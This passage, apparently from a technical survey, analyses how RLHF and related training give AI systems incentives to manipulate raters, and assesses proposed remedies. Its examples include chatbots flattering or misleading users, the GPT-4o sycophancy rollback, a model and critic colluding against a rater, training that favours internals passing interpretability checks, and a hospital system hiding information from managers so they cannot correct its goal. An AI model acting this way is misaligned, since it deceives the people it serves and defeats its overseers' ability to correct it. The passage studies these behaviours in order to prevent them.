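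Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner optimises only for the current round, but the selection step favours learners benefiting from earlier cooperation. Larger populations and more frequent selection led to more failures.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, failed for a different reason. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so in its experience cooperation coincides with high reward. The estimated value of cooperating now therefore wrongly includes the benefit of having cooperated before.

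A supervised test gave a similar result. The learner had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, but it could make one easier to predict next time by guessing too high for the other. Population-based training often produced learners that did this, but ordinary training did not.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that could change readers' interests and drive some readers away. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The simulation assumed that articles affect readers, so it is evidence about learning algorithms, not about how easily people are influenced.

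A developer who compares several versions of a chatbot runs a selection step of this kind. Suppose one version always flatters, another is always candid, and each keeps the same users. In the first session, the candid version scores 0.7 and the flattering one 0.6. From the second session on, the flattering version scores $0.7 - 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.9$ per session, while the candid one still scores 0.7. A developer who tests them for two or more sessions will therefore select the flattering version, even if training credited each reply only with its own rating.

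Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which rotates learners through different copies of the environment so that when one learner changes its environment, another benefits. For the chatbots, developers would randomly assign each user to a version before each session. Both versions would then meet equally many previously flattered users, and the candid version would score higher, 0.85 to 0.75. In the experiments, context swapping reduced failures in the prisoner's dilemma and the prediction test to nearly the level of ordinary training, though cooperation could still reach 20% with small populations and very frequent selection. It did not work well in the news simulation.

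### Starting each round with a fresh model

The third path runs through the reward model. Reward models become less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from the ones people compared, so developers collect new ratings and retrain. Anthropic used a version of this procedure for an early assistant in 2022, in which each round also restarted training from the original language model instead of continuing with the latest policy.

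One argument is that starting each training round with a new policy removes any incentive to change raters' beliefs. A policy's outputs may make raters easier to please, but developers will have replaced that policy by the time those raters' judgments supply rewards. The reward goes to a successor, so no path leads from the policy's outputs through the raters' beliefs to its own reward.

This is correct for the path through retraining, provided that nobody rates the outputs live while the policy is still learning. If a person's rating is the immediate reward, the path through $B_1$ to $R_1$ remains, and replacing the model afterwards does not affect it.

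The incentive is missing mainly because of the credit rule, rather than the fresh start. Even if the developers kept the same network for round 2, ordinary RLHF would score the outputs it writes in that round and adjust it according to those scores. It would not go back and credit the round 1 outputs with reward that came from having changed the raters.

Keeping the same network between rounds allows a habit to carry over. If a tendency to flatter made raters like flattery more in round 1, the network starts round 2 with that tendency and is trained with a reward model that favours it. This resembles the correlation that caused the error in Q-learning. Starting each round with a fresh network removes the inherited habit but leaves the changed raters and their data.

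Suppose labellers at first rate the accurate, hedged reply $a$ at 0.7 and the confident, wrong reply $c$ at 0.6. The first policy learns to prefer $a$ but still writes $c$ sometimes. After reading hundreds of confident replies, the labellers come to trust that style and rate $c$ at 0.9. The next reward model learns the new ratings, so a new policy that maximises its score writes $c$ and misleads people, even though training rewarded neither policy for changing the labellers.

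Fresh ratings don't necessarily correct a change in a rater's preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that once a system has locked a person into a set of preferences, retraining the reward model may only record the person's wish to keep them. Developers could avoid this by recruiting new labellers for every round, unless using the chatbot had already changed those labellers' preferences.

The argument also covers only how each policy learns. Developers choose which data, settings and checkpoints to carry forward, and they may prefer those that earned high ratings over several rounds. This outer loop of selection can favour procedures that make raters easier to please, even when every policy starts afresh. With few rounds and candidates, the selection is probably weak.

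### Alignment tampering

In *Alignment Tampering* (ICML, 2026), Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee tested what happens when a model's own outputs shape the preference data used to train it. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not. For each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers by helpfulness and harmlessness.

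In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the winning answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the losing answer did. A survey of human raters found a similar imbalance, 36% to 1.3%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time. But a comparison records only which answer won, so the reward model learned to favour the word as well as the quality. On new pairs with similar content, it scored the answer with "AI" higher 77% of the time.

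Training against this reward model raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%, and so did direct preference optimisation. The effect did not depend on the trigger phrase. Hahm and colleagues also built models that associated good answers with sexism, praise for brands such as Tesla, or a wish to keep existing. When they generated up to 16 answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, all nine biases they tried became more common.

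This is an effect of the model on its training data, not evidence that it had an incentive to affect it. The researchers built the link between quality and bias into the starting model, and nothing rewarded that model for how its answers would later affect the reward model. Hahm and colleagues distinguish alignment tampering from manipulation that aims to maximise reward, and say tampering does not require the model to know it is in training. They leave open whether such links arise naturally.

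In the next stage, a policy in training has a control incentive on the word, because using it raises the score once the reward model favours it. To test this stage separately, Hahm and colleagues trained two other models, which did not have the link, on the tampered preferences. With PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, mentions of AI still rose, but by much less, from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other.

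Another test replaced the tampered reward model with four independent ones and kept the model with the link. All four gave slightly higher scores to answers without the word "AI" when the content was similar. Mentions of AI still became more common when these scores were used to select among the model's outputs. An optimal policy would have written good answers without the word, but this model rarely did, so selecting its best answers also favoured the word. When the researchers made biased and unbiased answers about equally good, the bias stopped growing.

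In their experiment with repeated rounds, they collected new comparisons from the best policy of each round, added them to the old ones, retrained the reward model and then trained again from the initial model. The bias still rose quickly in the first three rounds, but it slowed in the fourth and was much weaker in the fifth. By then, nearly all the new answers mentioned AI, so the word no longer distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones. Quality also improved more slowly. The initial model already had the link, so every round began with it. Starting again therefore helps only if the original model does not have the problem. GPT-4.1 did all the ranking, so the experiment does not test whether raters' beliefs change between rounds.

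### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. By April 27, the company saw that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On April 28, it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

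The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It also said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

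Users' ratings of past replies shaped the reward for a later model, so there was a causal path through retraining. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that training credited a reply with its effect on a user's later sessions or on the next reward signal. The incentive within a single reply is enough to explain the flattery, since users who like agreement will reward it immediately. OpenAI was also cautious about causes and did not publish a comparison that removed the feedback signal or the memory changes one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown.

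The decision to launch was also a selection step. OpenAI tries candidate models on a small share of users and looks at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it launched the update based on the users' response.

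OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In the flattery example, this amounts to raising $\gamma$. If flattery gains 0.1 now but loses 0.3 in the next session because users tire of it, a $\gamma$ above one third would make candour optimal. If flattery instead loses 0.1 now and gains 0.3 later, raising $\gamma$ from 0.2 to 0.5 would make a candid model start to flatter. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how users' satisfaction changes after weeks of flattery, and neither account gives data on that.

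## Which changes to training remove the incentive

Shorter horizons, new policies in each round and rewards for predicted clicks all remove some of the paths from a reply through a person to the reward. Other proposals give the rater better information, penalise changes in people, or compute the reward as if the person had not changed. To judge a proposal, one can redraw the diagram and check for directed paths from the output $Y$ through the rater's beliefs $B_1$ or preferences $P_1$ to the reward. If the paths are gone, one still has to work out which useful behaviour the change also stops rewarding.

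### Critics and feedback on internals

In scalable oversight, AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. For example, a critic might read the output and tell the rater about its mistakes. This adds a node $H$ to the diagram for the critic's report, with arrows $Y \to H \to B_1$. It removes no nodes or arrows, so the control incentives on the rater remain. As with the AI adviser described earlier, there is also a control incentive on the report.

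A critic can still change which reply is optimal. In the text-only example, the accurate reply $a$ earned 0.7 and the confident, wrong reply $c$ earned 0.9. Suppose a critic has no effect on $a$ but exposes the error in $c$ with probability $d$, lowering the rater's belief in $c$ from 0.9 to 0.1. Reply $c$ then earns $0.9 - 0.8d$, so $a$ is optimal if $d$ is above 0.25. But if the model finds a wording of $c$ whose error the critic catches only 10% of the time, that wording earns 0.82 and beats $a$.

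Ward and colleagues therefore think it is important to find out whether weaker systems can help supervise more capable ones. They also worry that the critic and the model could work together to manipulate the rater. They discuss critics that use functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses its whole policy based partly on how others respond to it. Such a critic could get the model to cooperate with it even if both systems optimized only for the current step. This influence runs between the two policies, so it appears only in a diagram with mechanism nodes.

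Developers could also show the rater an interpretation $I$ of the network's internal activations, such as a warning that the network is planning to deceive. If the internals $N$ count as the decision, the new path is $N \to I \to B_1 \to J \to R$. The interpretation admits a control incentive, so training may favour internals that produce a harmless-looking interpretation, whether or not they are harmless. The paths through the output remain.

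If developers use the tool only to inspect the finished model, the interpretation has no path to the reward. But if they discard every model whose interpretation looks suspicious and train another, they select for models that pass the inspection.

### Penalties for influence and agreement

An impact penalty subtracts something from the reward when the system changes a person. With $\bar P_1$ for the preferences that the person would have had under some baseline, such as the system doing nothing, the objective is

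$$U = R - \lambda\, d(P_1, \bar P_1),$$

where $d$ measures distance and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The old path from preferences to the reward remains, and the penalty adds another. Ward and colleagues point out that the system now gains by keeping preferences at the baseline, and may try to stop people from developing new interests.

Suppose one answer about cooking earns 0.9 and sparks an interest in baking, which moves the person's preferences by 0.5. A duller answer earns 0.7 and leaves their preferences unchanged. The duller answer is optimal once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.4. The penalty would be the same if the first answer had sparked an interest in gambling that moved preferences by the same distance, because the penalty depends on the size of the change and not on whether it is good.

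Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this approach on simulated users. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. They compared those changes with "safe" ones, such as no change, or the changes that would occur under random recommendations. On their measure, a recommender trained for long-term engagement was 35% worse than a short-sighted one, which was 40% worse than one trained with a penalty. They accept that no list of safe changes will be complete, so the method will also penalize harmless recommenders.

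Their measure is the difference between how much users value the chosen items under their actual preferences $u^{\pi}$ and how much they would have valued them under the safe preferences $u^{\text{safe}}$. If $x$ is the chosen item and its value to the user is $x \cdot u$, subtracting $\lambda$ times this difference gives

$$x\cdot u^{\pi} - \lambda\,(x\cdot u^{\pi} - x\cdot u^{\text{safe}}) = (1-\lambda)\, x\cdot u^{\pi} + \lambda\, x\cdot u^{\text{safe}}.$$

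At $\lambda = 1$, only the safe preferences determine an item's value. The actual preferences still affect which item the user picks, so a path through them remains.

A penalty can also target the reply instead of the person. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* notes that developers who can reliably detect agreement can simply penalise it, and cites a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which such penalties reduced sycophancy. The harder question, according to the paper, is whether sycophancy can be reduced without losing the other benefits of preference training.

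The earlier agreement example, which includes a bonus $t$ for stating the true opinion, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the model has access to the user's opinion and receives a penalty $\lambda$ for agreeing.

| | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | $1 + t - \lambda$ | $0.4$ |
| User is wrong | $1 - \lambda$ | $0.4 + t$ |

Telling the truth is optimal in both cases only if $\lambda$ lies between $0.6 - t$ and $0.6 + t$. A smaller penalty leaves the model agreeing with users who are wrong, and a larger one makes it contradict users who are right. The penalty works only to the extent that the ratings already contain evidence of the truth. If users can't check anything, $t$ is 0 and no penalty makes telling the truth optimal in both cases.

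### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes protecting "delicate state" by changing how training computes the reward. Delicate state is a part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs.

Write $Z$ for the protected node, $a$ for the agent's action and $\bar a$ for a default action. Ordinary training uses the utility that follows from $a$, including its effect through $Z$. A path-specific objective instead uses

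$$\mathcal{U}_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}},$$

the utility that $a$ would produce if $Z$ had the value it takes under the default action. The definition of a control incentive uses the same kind of nested counterfactual. The action can still change $Z$ in the world, but the reward ignores that change. In the diagram that describes training, no path runs from the action to $Z$, so there is no control incentive on it.

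#### The ice cream and the river

In one example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short route, beside a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long route | Earns 1 and ends | Earns 1 and ends |
| Take the short route | Earns 0, nothing happens | Earns 10 and ends |
| Push the person | Earns 0, person falls in the river | Nothing happens |

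An ordinary agent pushes the person, takes the short route and earns a total reward of 10. With the path-specific objective, training computes every reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing the person and taking the short route then earns 0, so the agent takes the long route and earns 1.

If the person has already fallen into the river for some other reason, the baseline is "in the river" and the short route earns 10, so the agent takes it. The agent therefore responds to the person's position but gains nothing by changing it, including by helping the person out of the river, if it could.

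A penalty of 11 for pushing would also work here, because pushing would then total −1. Farquhar and colleagues intend path-specific objectives for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty. Unlike an impact penalty, a path-specific objective gives the agent no reason to prevent the protected state from changing.

#### Protecting preferences or beliefs

In RLHF, the method could protect the rater's preferences. In the example of the faulty date-counting program, Ben's rating would fall from 0.9 to 0.2 if the reward used the weight he originally put on working code. Ana's rating would stay at 0.92, because her error came from a false belief rather than a changed preference.

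Protecting the rater's beliefs would remove too much, because the reward would no longer depend on whether the reply is accurate. Suppose training computes the reward as if the rater always believed the reply with probability 0.5. In the text-only example, the accurate reply $a$ then scores 0.6 and $c$ scores 0.5, but only because this rater likes hedged answers. If the rater preferred confident answers by the same 0.1, $c$ would win by 0.6 to 0.5. An answer key would make no difference, because the reward would not depend on anything the rater learned from it.

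Sahbane, Ward and Åslund found this problem in two small games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023). In the first, a player who is usually strong but sometimes weak chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent then decides whether to attack. The player earns 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for choosing the action that suits their strength. Ordinary training teaches a weak player to bluff by defending. When the researchers removed the path from the player's move to the opponent's decision, the player learned to retreat when weak.

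In the second game, one player sees a hidden number and sends a signal, and the other bets on the number. The first player usually earns by helping the second bet correctly, but occasionally earns more by misleading them. All of the first player's reward comes from influencing the bet, so the agent learned nothing when that path to reward was removed.

Sahbane and colleagues instead used a shield, which checks each new policy for deception during training and accepts only honest ones. Training with the shield found the best honest policy in both games. A shield keeps the causal path and restricts the policies, so it allows teaching. But this one needed a safe policy to start from and checked every possible situation, which may be impossible outside small games. It also needs a definition of deception that a program can test.

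#### The stability assumption

An agent can still influence raters when training no longer rewards it for doing so. A path-specific objective is therefore safe only if the protected state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is stable but open to manipulation to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but not under random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already encounter influences in many directions. They know of no general way to prove that a state is stable, though a single harmful case can disprove it.

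"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" tests its method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, where users become more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific objective slowed the change in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But interests still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the system picked articles at random. An accurate recommender keeps showing people their favourite topics, which strengthens those interests whether or not training rewards the change.

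RLHF with a frozen reward model is another reason for doubt, since the policy can still learn to mislead readers even though their beliefs can't affect the score. Random text may leave readers' beliefs unchanged, but text that training has selected for sounding convincing may still shift them.

The designer also has to choose a baseline. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the state normally changes, or freezing the state at its current value. The baseline must not depend on the agent's action, or the incentive returns. Beyond a single step, designers generally cannot determine the path-specific effect from experiments alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions about people. Someone also has to decide what to protect, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision.

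### Scoring by initial preferences

Freezing preferences at their starting value is the simplest baseline for a long conversation. In their work on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues call the result the initial-reward objective:

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

One change is to score every step as the person would have at the start, in state $\theta_0$. No action can change $\theta_0$, so the system cannot get more reward by making the person easier to please.

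If Bob starts out hating conspiracy theories, the best policy under this objective is to do nothing, which earns 10 per step. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his preferences, the best policy always shows him conspiracy theories. If he later changed his mind on his own, the system would ignore his new wishes and turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Similarly, if a therapy client initially endorsed an unhealthy way of thinking, a chatbot could keep encouraging it after the client would otherwise have begun to question it.

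Initial scoring can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being one, valuing it at −10 per step. If the assistant is scored by his original ambition, its best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one.

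Initial scoring removes the arrow from a person's later preferences to the judgment, but leaves any arrow from those preferences to what the person does. If Derek has to change to write poems, and the original Derek values the poems, a path runs from the assistant's action through Derek's changed state to the reward. A control incentive is then possible even though the scorer is frozen.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found flaws in all of them. Besides initial reward and those that let influence pay directly, they considered four others:

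| Objective | How it judges an action | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | By the preferences the person would have had without the system | Can still favour harmful influence, and gives no credit for helping people improve on those preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, but only among policies that leave the person's development unchanged | May allow little more than doing nothing |
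| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and it can still favour influence away from those preferences |
| Unambiguous desirability | Accepts a policy only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as inaction | May rule out everything except inaction |

In Bob's case, only inaction passes the last test. His original self objects to every conspiracy theory, so no policy that shows him one can satisfy both of his selves. A tutor might pass the test if the pupil approved of the lessons both before and after taking them.

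### Reward-tampering remedies when beliefs can change

Farquhar and colleagues show that several older remedies are special cases of path-specific objectives. Many of them come from research on reward tampering, in which an agent raises its reward by interfering with the process that computes it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* analysed such remedies on the assumption that what the human wants stays fixed. If an agent can change what a person believes and wants, the diagram needs a path from the agent's actions through the person's beliefs to the feedback, and some of the remedies fail.

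| Remedy | Incentive to control beliefs? | Further requirement or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge future steps by the current reward function, and plan for changes to it | Possible | The agent may resist correction |
| Do the same, but plan as if the function will never change | No | Behaviour may become erratic when the function does change |
| Learn the reward directly from people's feedback | Possible | The agent may influence people to give easier feedback |
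| Use the reward function that a fixed, safe policy would have led to | No | A model of how beliefs change, and a policy known to be safe |
| Use a path-specific objective | Not on the protected beliefs | A way to separate those beliefs from the rest |

These results come from an informal reading of the diagrams, without proofs or experiments.

The first remedy fails because the agent can protect its current goal by influencing what people know. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to shorten waiting times. If managers learned that short appointments led to missed diagnoses, they would change the system's goal. That change would lead to worse results by the current goal, so the system has an incentive to keep the managers from finding out. Its action affects their beliefs, which affect its next reward function, which affects its later actions and, through them, the waiting times. This causal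 path is absent if the agent plans as if its goal will never change.

Direct learning fails for a simpler reason. If feedback determines the reward and the agent can influence the person giving it, the agent can gain by making that person easier to satisfy. This problem doesn't arise when the person's wishes are fixed, because the agent can then only learn what they are.

A counterfactual reward, the fourth remedy, avoids both problems in theory. To compute it, developers need to know what the person would have said after talking to a safe policy instead of the one being trained. The safe policy would have to ask about the person's wishes without leading them, so the developers would have to know in advance which questions are leading.

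Path-specific objectives face a similar difficulty. The recommender simulation separated interests from loyalty and protected only interests. Beliefs are harder to separate because a patient's trust in a chatbot, understanding of a drug and view of whether the last answer was correct all affect one another and the rating.

### Judging with hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the rating until the rater has seen what a reply would lead to, rather than trying to protect the rater's beliefs. Ordinary feedback at the end of a chat depends on what the user expects to happen, and the chatbot can make those expectations too optimistic. Real consequences can be slow, costly or dangerous, so the method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate them. A simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, and the simulator shows the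 result. The evaluator compares two such interactions only after seeing their results.

In the diagram, the user's beliefs affect their decision, the decision and the facts produce an outcome, and the outcome affects the judgment:

$$Y \to B_1 \to \text{decision} \to \text{outcome} \to J \to R.$$

The diagram still admits a control incentive on the user's beliefs. The evaluator also remembers the conversation, so there may still be a direct path from the user's beliefs to the evaluator's judgment. But a false belief that leads to a bad purchase now tends to lower the reward.

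Liang and colleagues argue that this works even with an inaccurate simulator, because the chatbot's words do not affect the simulator's errors. That holds only if the simulator works out the result of a decision without using the chatbot's claims. If it reads the conversation and treats those claims as true, the reply has a new path to the simulated outcome, and the chatbot can gain by misleading the simulator.

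They also prove that hindsight feedback approaches the feedback a person would give after seeing every consequence, as the simulation gets longer. The possible error in the difference between two options' total rewards is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline{r})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $N$ is the number of simulated steps, $\gamma$ is the weight on each further step, and rewards lie between $\underline r$ and $\bar r$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 after ten steps and below 0.1 only after 43. Short simulations therefore suit choices whose consequences arrive quickly, like buying a television.

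#### Results with simulated users and people

The main experiment simulated an online shop in which the chatbot could see the features of three products and the user could not. The user's true utility was 0 if they bought nothing, −1 if they bought a product without the feature they needed, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid. Llama-3.1-70B served as the user, the evaluator and the simulator, and produced 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

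Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots trained by each method. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated it again and decided whether to return the product.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users: rating, from −1 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated users: true utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
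| People: first rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People's initial ratings of the two chatbots barely differ, and slightly favour the one that served them worse. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of the products had it, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

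A weaker simulator still helped, but less. With the small chatbot's own base model simulating outcomes, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the stronger simulator. The benefit also extended unevenly to other tasks. Training with simulated outcomes only on the shop raised average accuracy on one set of hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate feedback. The sycophancy score on the same benchmark improved only from 0.685 to 0.667.

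This is good evidence that later information can correct ratings when the requirement is clear and the result comes quickly. It is weaker evidence about training on human feedback, because a language model supplied all the training feedback and people tested only the finished chatbots.

The study with people also gave no further information to those who bought nothing, so their second rating could not reflect a good purchase that the chatbot had talked them out of. If training used the same rule, it could reward the chatbot for needlessly discouraging purchases, like the steering in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment. Showing non-buyers what they had missed would fix this problem.

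### Telling the model how suggestible the rater is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) leaves suggestible raters in the training data and labels them. In an experiment on sycophancy, the model gets a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and outputs whether the answer is correct. A label shows how much the evaluator rewards agreement, on a scale $s$. When the user is wrong, the model receives a reward of 1 for disagreeing and $s$ for agreeing. When the user is right, it receives at least 1 for agreeing and 0 for disagreeing.

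An optimal policy therefore endorses wrong answers only when $s$ is above 1. Training uses values from 0.5 to 1.5, and the developers then deploy the model with the label set to 0. The hypothesis is that the model will treat a label of 0 as a sign of a strict evaluator and stop agreeing with errors.

The label adds an information link but doesn't remove any path, so during training the evaluator's judgment admits the same control incentive as before. The method deliberately teaches the model to tell suggestible evaluators from strict ones, the skill Williams and colleagues' chatbots used against vulnerable users. It works only if the model follows the label at deployment, even when a user's messages suggest they would welcome agreement. Developers also need to know how suggestible each evaluator is, which is easy to arrange in arithmetic tasks but hard to measure in people.

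### What a rater has to be open to

Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, considers a manipulator who can make a person behave in any way. If the manipulator's choice does not depend on what the person wants, the person's behaviour gives no information about what they want. An observer who doesn't know whether the person was manipulated can also lose this information, even if no manipulation took place.

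Ward suggests having AI systems assume that people want similar things. A system could then learn about its user's wishes from other people's choices, which would give it an incentive to observe those choices instead of distorting them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this incentive lasts only until the system has learned what it can, and Ward agreed that this is a problem. The assumption that people want similar things may also be false.

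Ratings would be equally uninformative if neither $B_1$ nor $P_1$ depended on $Y$, because every reply to a given prompt would get the same rating, apart from noise. Protecting $P_1$ alone avoids this, because the rater can still learn what the reply says and whether it is right. But the rater can learn this only if the reply changes $B_1$, and a convincing reply can hide an error through the same path.
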